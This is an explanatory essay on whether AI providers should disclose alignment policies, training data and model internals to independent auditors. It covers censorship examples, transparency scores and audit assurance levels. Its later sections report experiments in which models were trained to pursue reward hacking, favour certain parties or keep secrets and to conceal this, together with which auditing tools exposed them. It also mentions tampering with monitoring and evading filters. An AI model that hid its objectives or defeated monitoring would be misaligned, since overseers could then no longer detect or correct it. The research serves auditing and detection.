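# Disclosing AI Alignment Policies, Training Data and Model Internals to Independent Auditors

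## What would an auditor of AI alignment need to see?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, alignment covers what the model answers or refuses, which viewpoints it favours and what tone it takes. The definition does not specify whose intentions count. In practice, the provider (the company or body that develops the model and places it on the market) makes most alignment choices, sometimes under government pressure. Users seldom learn which rules shape the answers they see.

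Independent auditors are outside people or organisations that check a provider's claims against evidence. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods can serve a censor as readily as a safety team. As one remedy, they want providers to release the policies, datasets and internals of commercial models, which are often hidden from the public, "at least to independent auditors".

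An auditor would need to see several kinds of material. The alignment policy is the set of written rules that a provider trains or instructs its model to follow. It may include a published specification or constitution, refusal rules, guidelines for the people who rate answers, and the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Alignment data are the examples, preference ratings, refusal sets and practice tasks that a provider uses to shape the model's behaviour after its initial, general training. Model internals are the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the values that the model computes while it runs) and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Pretraining data are the far larger body of text from which the model first learned.

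### Three places to put a rule

Suppose a government says its army killed a few dozen people at a demonstration forty years ago, but historians put the number in the thousands. A provider decides that its model will give the official figure and decline to discuss any other. The provider can introduce this rule at three points.

The earliest stage is pre-training, when the model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Providers first filter out duplicates, personal information, adult sites and low-quality pages, using crude tools such as keyword lists and blocked domains as well as classifiers, which are smaller models that score each page. The same tools will remove pages about the killings if someone adds the place and the date to the keyword list. Removing a viewpoint rather than a named event takes a classifier and more skill. Ball and Hackemann rate this kind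 of intervention as the most expensive, because it requires control of the whole training process, and the deepest, because a model cannot produce information missing from its pre-training unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. They cite 2024 reporting by the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" material and compiling keywords that offend against "core socialist values".

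After pre-training, a model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the provider trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Other methods replace much of the human rating with written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against a list of principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the model to reason over a set of policies before it answers. Our provider could therefore tell annotators to prefer answers with the official figure, add one sentence to the principles, or train the model on questions about the killings paired with refusals.

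Post-training changes the weights, so its effects persist, but they are shallower than those of filtering. Further training can erode them, and cleverly worded prompts can bypass them. The documented example is again from China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

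The last point comes at run time, after training. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider places before the conversation and often hides from the user. Many also have classifiers that check the user's message or the model's reply and block what they flag. The provider can put the rule about the killings in either one at almost no cost. The rule takes effect immediately, and the provider can remove it just as fast. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a filter on the output. Changes to a system prompt seem to explain sudden political shifts in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

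To someone typing a question, the three versions of the rule may look the same. The evidence they leave is different.

| Where the rule sits | Written policy | Data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training filter | Keyword and domain lists, filter settings | A gap between the text collected and the text used | Little knowledge of the killings to recover |
| Post-training | Annotator guidelines, principles, refusal rules | Preference pairs and refusal examples about the killings | A difference between checkpoints before and after; the knowledge probably survives underneath |
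| Run time | System prompt, blocking rules | The classifier's training examples, logs of blocked replies | Nothing in the model itself |

A model may also withhold information even if nobody wrote a rule requiring it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models did so when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship had already shaped the Chinese text available for training. An auditor who finds our model giving the official figure has to consider that the omission may come from the training data rather than a decision by the provider.

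### What each kind of access can answer

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more. It works well for testing how the system responds, but only to the inputs the auditor thought to try. For example, an auditor could ask about the killings in ten languages and fifty phrasings and count how often the model gives only the official figure.

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that auditors can often learn enough by testing the trained model without examining its internals, much as a car can be crash-tested without taking the engine apart. They also argue that training data and descriptions of the training procedure reveal less than people expect. The same data can produce a hiring model that discriminates or one that does not, depending on how the developer uses it, so the data alone cannot show how the finished system behaves.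 A description of the training procedure has the same weakness and also discloses the most trade secrets. Only access to the trained model lets an auditor test the system people will use.

This is a good argument when the auditor has a fixed criterion, such as equal treatment of job applicants, but an auditor of alignment usually doesn't have one. If nobody outside the company suspects a rule about this particular demonstration, nobody will ask about it, and there are far too many possible questions to find it by trial and error. A suspicious answer also doesn't reveal its source. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that black-box access does not let an auditor study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. The auditor in our example would see a refusal but could not tell which row of the table above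 it belongs in.

White-box access is the ability to inspect or modify a model's internals. It lets an auditor investigate what the model contains, including what it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for signs of pandering in sample conversations. White-box access lets the auditor train a small classifier on the model's activations to test whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, that is stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations that the model will treat the two groups alike.

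Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, is another white-box technique and suits our case better. Suppose the auditor fine-tunes the model to answer history questions frankly, using examples that don't mention the killings. If the model then gives the historians' estimates, it already had the knowledge and post-training had suppressed it. If it doesn't, a pre-training filter becomes more likely, but this is weaker evidence than finding the estimates would be, because the methods for reading a model's knowledge are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

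There are also intermediate levels of access. Under grey-box access, the auditor gets some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any analysis they like on the provider's servers but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers material around the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results, and conversations with staff. An auditor can use it to learn who decided what, and why. An auditor would need this access to find the annotator guideline that contains the official figure, or to find that no such guideline exists and the gap came from the web text. These documents also improve the other tests. Someone who has read the refusal rules knows what to ask the model, which greatly reduces the main weakness of black-box testing.

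For a rule like ours, the written policy and the training data matter most, and it is a little odd that so much discussion of audits concentrates on the weights. But the documents come from the provider, so an auditor can learn from them only what the provider says its rules are. The auditor still needs the model to check that those rules are in force and that there are no others.

### Who is doing the seeing

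A claim that a provider "discloses" its training data means little unless it specifies to whom. Competitors and attackers can read whatever a provider publishes, so providers decide what to publish with both in mind. Customers, especially businesses that build products on a model, may get more documentation under contract, but often not much more. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a report on Stanford University's annual AI Index, describes buyers who cannot see into the training process and have to rely on observed performance and on monitoring after deployment. Public authorities can demand documents by law and keep them confidential. Auditors fall somewhere between the authorities and the public because they see confidential material, under a contract or a statute, and publish a conclusion about it, perhaps after redacting the provider's secrets.

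### What is public today

Some companies publish a good part of their alignment policy. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution each set out how the company wants its models to behave. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the best measure of how common such openness is and how far it extends. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each specified piece of information a company had made public.

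Four of the indicators concern behaviour policy. They measure whether a company discloses which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits; the characteristics it wants in the model's responses; the default system prompt for at least one product; and the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Another twelve cover how the company acquired its data, and five cover that data's properties, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. The percentages below are the share of points each company won.

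| Company (model) | Behaviour policy | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 75% | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral (Medium 3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 67% | 31% | 15% |

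Companies are much more willing to publish their rules than the data used to train models to follow them. A high score in the first column shows that a company published a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is complete or that the model follows it.

OpenAI's entry in the Index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, marks as "Not disclosed" both the main sources of newly written human data and the instructions that OpenAI gives to the people who produce it. Those instructions are as much alignment policy as any published specification, and in our example they might well contain the official casualty figure. The report also quotes OpenAI's statement that its pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". It gives some detail on personal information and sexual content, but no full account of what the filters remove. The filters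 could include the keyword list from our example, and a reader of OpenAI's public documents couldn't tell.

Disclosure of training methods is little better. Only about half of the companies describe the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM released code that others could use to train and run the model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give everyone white-box access, but their training data mostly stay private. Five of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Meta, release their flagship models this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An auditor can fine-tune DeepSeek's model to find out what it learned about the 1989 Tiananmen Square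 crackdown, but still cannot read the instructions that made it refuse to discuss the subject.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a stricter test, in which 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged, but companies also became less transparent. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the index dropped from 74% to 30%. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for Anthropic and five other companies. The scores describe flagship models as of May 2025 and are becoming dated, but no later edition seems to have replaced them. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca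 de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October 2026, still describes the index as in its third edition.

The Index counts only public information, so an auditor may have seen material in confidence even where a company scored zero. One indicator gives a point to companies that name a financially independent party with direct access to their training data. At least 11 of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, did not earn that point.

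## Why disclose to independent auditors instead of the public or no one?

Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools", so how well a method works doesn't show what it is used for. A model that refuses very reliably may be very safe or very effectively censored, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing what the provider wanted it to refuse.

Ball and Hackemann worry about censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it, often without the user noticing. Since all alignment suppresses or alters some output, they need a line between misuse and ordinary practice. They concede that where the line falls often depends on the judge's own culture, as it does between free speech and punishable hate speech. But even on the strictest definition, they count alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as the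 freedom of expression and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor contest them. Secrecy is part of the wrong in the second case. A provider that announces it has slanted its model towards its owner's opinions may still be behaving badly, but its users know about the slant.

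They also rate how hard each method is to turn to such ends, and how deep the effects go.

| | Pre-training filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
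| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These are judgements, not measurements, but they affect how an audit would have to work. One careful inspection of the pre-training filters stays useful for as long as the model does. But a provider can rewrite a system prompt after the audit, and a one-time disclosure would not cover the change.

The disclosure Ball and Hackemann propose would let outsiders evaluate models systematically, compare them, and hold providers to account for how they set and enforce their objectives. They call for disclosure "at least to independent auditors", so auditors seem to be the minimum they would accept. They spend only a few sentences on the proposal and don't say who the auditors would be or what they would check. They also admit that the proposal does not deal with a provider beyond the law's reach or a state that is itself the malicious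 actor.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a much more detailed plan. It defines an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

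The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. In January 2026 he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit based on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilots but does not mainly intend to be the auditor itself. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so these co-authors have some stake in the demand for audits.

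Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the others. A developer may run many versions at once, including some with different safeguards for particular customers or government agencies. An auditor who checked only the public chatbot could miss objectionable rules in another version. A finding can also go out of date when the company changes a system prompt or a filter, even if the underlying model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic inspections of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

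Not every audit can go this deep, so they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access given at the level below. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Black-box access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
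| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Grey-box access; some training data and logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high (years) | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
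| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions that show how much the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to let an auditor make the same kind of statement with enough confidence to support a treaty, even if the company was actively trying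 to cheat.

In the earlier example of the provider with a rule about the official death toll, an AAL-1 auditor could switch off the safety classifiers and see whether the refusals stopped, which would expose a run-time filter. The auditor would still have to accept the company's word about training. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview policy staff, read records of decisions and look through part of the training data. But a sample could easily miss a few refusal examples, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sample is representative. The auditor would get the complete training data only at AAL-3. A less demanding option seems possible, in which an AAL-2 auditor also gets all of the alignment data, which are far smaller than the pre-training text.

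Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing as they fully define it did not exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had black-box access, and their assessments covered a single point in time and focused on models, with little about the companies. They rated the best existing work AAL-1 and cited METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

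Brundage and colleagues' plan has a gap on alignment policy. It covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse of AI systems by malicious actors, behaviour that developers and users did not intend, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If a provider makes its model hide a massacre, the behaviour is intended, so the second category does not apply, and the other three do not obviously cover it either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, has made a similar criticism of industry proposals. In a paper she co-wrote, described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she notes that they mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Brundage and colleagues accept that others may prefer a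 different scope, and most of the arrangements they propose would also work for a broader audit if someone asked for one.

### Auditing the training plan

A single successful test of a finished model can prove that it has some ability. Showing what the model tends to do, such as whether it follows a rule about what it tells people, is much harder. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, observes that this would take a representative sample of the enormous number of situations the model might meet. Researchers still have this problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to use test results to learn much about behaviour outside the test settings.

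In a framework proposed in 2023, Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research trace an AI system's effects on the world back through the decisions that produced them, and give auditors a role at each step. They propose audits of training design, as well as evaluations of the system and audits of its security, its deployment and the company's governance.

A training design audit examines which data a developer plans to select and filter, which algorithms it will use, and what each stage of training is for. For the most powerful systems, developers would register large training runs in advance and wait for approval. The developer, the auditors and the regulator would each assess the risks, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision. Auditors would be able to evaluate the training data. They can check it once, before training starts, if the developer has already collected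 it, but they have to keep checking throughout training if the model learns from data it generates along the way.

Developers would also have to publish a detailed alignment strategy or show it to auditors. This strategy is the overall plan behind the training runs. It differs from a list of what the model may say, but an auditor could hardly assess one without asking about the other.

A training design audit is useful here because an auditor who sees the keyword list before pre-training can object while the missing pages are still easy to restore. After pre-training, the auditor would have to infer the gap from what the model does not know. But Cen and colleagues' objection still applies, because neither the data nor a description of the procedure determines how the finished model behaves. Sharkey and colleagues similarly concede that a model can infer some of what a filter removed from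 related material left in the data. The audit is therefore better evidence of what the provider meant to do than of what it achieved.

The auditors' role also overlaps awkwardly with censorship. The framework covers extreme risks, not issues such as bias, but it would have auditors evaluate data on dangerous subjects and "filter as appropriate", which means they would help decide what a model never learns. This may be acceptable for instructions on making illegal drugs, one of Sharkey and colleagues' examples, but filtering is the tool that Ball and Hackemann warn about. An auditor who has approved a filter is also badly placed to criticise it later.

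### Publication and self-reporting

A large advantage of full publication over any auditor is that nobody chooses who looks. Historians, journalists, competitors and users could all read the rules, and a reader from the country a guideline concerns might recognise a slant that a hired expert would miss. Users could also compare models before choosing one.

Brundage and colleagues think that public transparency alone can't support well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Some are trade secrets, and some would help attackers. For example, someone who knows exactly what a safety filter detects can write prompts that evade it. Companies already withhold details of how people might use their models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The auditor's tests need protection too. Apollo Research's *Theories of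 Change for AI Auditing* warns that once developers know the tests, they may train their systems to pass them, directly or indirectly, and suggests keeping some tests secret.

Secrecy makes a blocklist harder to evade whether it covers poisons or a government's embarrassments, so the security argument applies equally to bad safeguards. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing it, a libertarian view that jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's restrictions, are a form of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks that people use to escape internet censorship. Someone who doesn't hold this view could still reasonably distrust a provider that declares its whole rulebook too sensitive to show. A filter's training examples may well help an attacker, but most of a written policy would not, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish much of theirs.

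Publication can't show that nothing has been left out. Only an auditor with access to the data, the model and the staff can compare a published specification with the instructions that annotators receive.

Self-reporting is the easiest option for a company, which already knows its systems and doesn't have to share secrets with outsiders. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms in this area for themselves. Brundage and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that is also competing on speed and capability, and managers may press them to narrow their questions or sign off early. Second, even without pressure, close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts.

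A company shares the public's interest in finding faults that could cause accidents, because a disaster would hurt its business too. But if it deliberately slanted a model, perhaps at a government's request, it would have a strong reason to leave that out of its reports. Self-reporting is therefore much weaker evidence about alignment policy than about, say, security flaws.

It seems sensible, then, to treat the materials differently. Companies can publish their rules with little danger. Training data and model internals are riskier to publish and take expertise to interpret, so auditors are most useful there. Auditors can also use them to check whether the published rules are complete.

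### Who pays, and who chooses

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that the auditor is independent. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of auditors will always put speed and cost before safety. He compares it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency's employee doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

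Scholl criticized a scheme in which AI companies choose among licensed verifiers and gain some protection from liability in return, but the incentive he describes exists wherever a company selects and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept that making payment independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor still wants to be hired the next year. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Apollo Research would have regulators choose the auditors, so that companies could not shop around.

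Government inspectors would avoid the commercial conflict altogether. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and partly to avoid giving a single institution all the power over AI oversight. I expect the second reason to matter more for alignment policy.

Ball and Hackemann cite the Trump administration's pressure on technology companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. Officials are poorly placed to certify that nobody has interfered with a model when the government they answer to has views on what it should say.

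### Can an auditor call a policy bad?

Suppose the auditor finds that the rule about the killings is written down, approved by management and faithfully applied. The auditor can report that the model fully complies with its policy, but it is unclear what authority the auditor would have to say the policy is wrong. Nobody elected the auditor, and expertise in machine learning gives it no special standing on questions of history or free speech.

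Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and they want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of validating the company's. One co-author, Dean W. Ball (not the Ball of Ball and Hackemann), writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that frontier models have no safety or security standards, but he opposes imposing them by law for now because he doubts policymakers could design them well. Sharkey and colleagues reject a pure compliance audit while standards are still emerging, and Apollo Research would let auditors help assess whether a company's alignment plans are "in line with public safety". In practice, auditors would therefore make some of the rules. Scholl doubts that anyone can insulate facts from politics, noting that vaccines are safe but the facts have not protected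 them from political dispute.

But restricting auditors to checking compliance would be worse. The provider in our example would pass and could advertise the result. Apollo Research lists this danger among the limits of auditing and calls it "safety-washing", where a developer uses an audit to hide its shortcomings.

It is better for the auditor to describe the policy without grading it. For example, an audit report could state that the model gives only the government's figure, that the company ordered this, and that its published rules don't mention it. Readers can then judge the policy themselves. Many of the most important findings are factual, such as whether unpublished rules exist, who asked for them, and whether the model treats similar events in other countries differently. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports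 this division of labour. It argues that developers should not make decisions about training and deployment alone, and that users, civil society and policymakers need trustworthy information to steer those decisions. Its six requirements for outside scrutiny are access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise, and they do not include a mandate to decide which values are right.

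Describing the rules only helps if the description reaches the public. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. The public version would have to include the rules about what a model tells its users, because without them readers would see only the finding that the company complied.

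Auditors will sometimes have to judge a rule, and they can then use an outside standard. Almost every state has formally committed itself to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so an auditor who reports that a rule conflicts with the right of access to information is not just imposing a personal preference. Such standards won't resolve disputes over hate speech, where auditors can do little more than report the rule and its effects.

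Disclosure to auditors does not by itself get a bad policy changed. Bogen, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Apollo Research wants regulators to be able to act on auditors' findings and stop a dangerous system from being released. This approach is harder to apply to a model's viewpoints because, as Ball and Hackemann note, the First Amendment may to some extent protect a private company in the United States that manipulates its own model. Pressure would then have to come from customers, and even complete information about a model's values does little for them if they have no other model to choose.

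## Does deeper access reveal problems that outside testing misses?

Casper and colleagues based their case against black-box audits on a review of existing techniques, not on a comparison of auditors with different kinds of access. Another weakness they noted is that a list of prompts can miss backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached its answer.

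Researchers have since tested the claim by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing which auditors find it. Deeper access helped in some experiments, but in others auditors did better with cleverer prompts.

### The hidden-objective experiment

The best-known experiment is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue "reward hacking", which means seeking high scores from whatever grades its answers, regardless of their quality, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

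*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the problem. The team that failed had only the API, through which ordinary customers send prompts and get answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts that team with a successful one that had the model's weights and training data.

Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result, but it is weak evidence. Only one team worked without deeper access, and it may have been less skilled than the others. Auditors vary in skill, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. A team also can't repeat the contest, because it would already know the answer. And since the other teams received both the weights and the data, the contest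 can't show which mattered more.

The experiment also included no problem-free model, so it could not measure how often deep access produces false alarms. An auditor of a commercial model needs to know that rate.

The way the objective was planted probably also helped the teams that had the training data, because the data included documents describing the behaviour. A provider that trained its model on refusals to discuss a massacre, as in the earlier example, would also leave explicit evidence in the data, whereas a bias that nobody intended would be less explicit there.

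### Repeating the game with AI auditors

A human team can't play the hidden-objective game twice, so Anthropic replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh repeatedly. Its investigator agent could chat with the target model, search that model's training data and use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a model's activations represent. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

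Anthropic reports that the key tools for winning were interpretability and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. This is better evidence than the contest between human teams, because the researchers could compare the same agent with and without a tool. However, they had also used this game to develop the agent, so its score may be inflated. The agents sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help a human auditor as much.

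A second agent from the same project only held conversations, running hundreds in parallel, and found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models. It found them by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

Access to internals may partly make up for missing training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in ordinary English, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Agents with this tool did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data. But the tool is trained only for good reconstruction, which doesn't directly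 require the descriptions to be true, so an auditor has to confirm each one some other way.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these are close to what an auditor of alignment policy would look for, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up.

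Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to reveal it, using a milder method for half and a more thorough one for the rest.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

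| Added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Gives the target raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Makes the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Supplies the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
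| Any of these three, without the helper | | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies 50 conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They outperformed the others because a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without it, agents often ignored the tools or used them badly.

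White-box tools did worse. On the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more thorough training, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

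One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But user sampling, which makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at different AI companies and saw the favouritism. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

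In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Again, prefilling was the most effective way to get the secret out, and white-box methods helped consistently but less.

These results count against the view that an auditor who sees more will find more, but they support outside testing less than they seem to. An auditor would still need the provider's permission to use the three best tools, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format. Also, no agent in AuditBench could read the target's training data, which was one of the two key tools in the hidden-objective game.

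The AuditBench models that are hardest to audit are probably also the most realistic for alignment policy, because providers mostly teach a model what to refuse by example, which is more like training on conversations than on documents. On models trained on conversations and trained more thoroughly not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training leaves clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually.

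### Which questions need internals?

Auditors can answer some questions from a model's outputs alone, because those questions are about what the model produces. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the target model. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped much more than access to the model's internals did. This fits the crash-test argument in *Auditing AI*.

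Access to internals helped more when auditors had to tell whether a language model was lying. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no activations averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer near the model's output, they averaged 0.92. Combining the 3,000 transcripts with that layer's activations raised the average to 0.98, and adding activations from deeper in the model made almost no difference. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit from a small part of the internals.

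But these scores are for the kinds of lie the auditors had trained on. On new kinds, the best-equipped auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind they did little better than chance. Seeing more of the model sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned quirks of their training examples. An auditor who trains a lie detector on invented examples can't assume it will catch a real provider's model withholding history.

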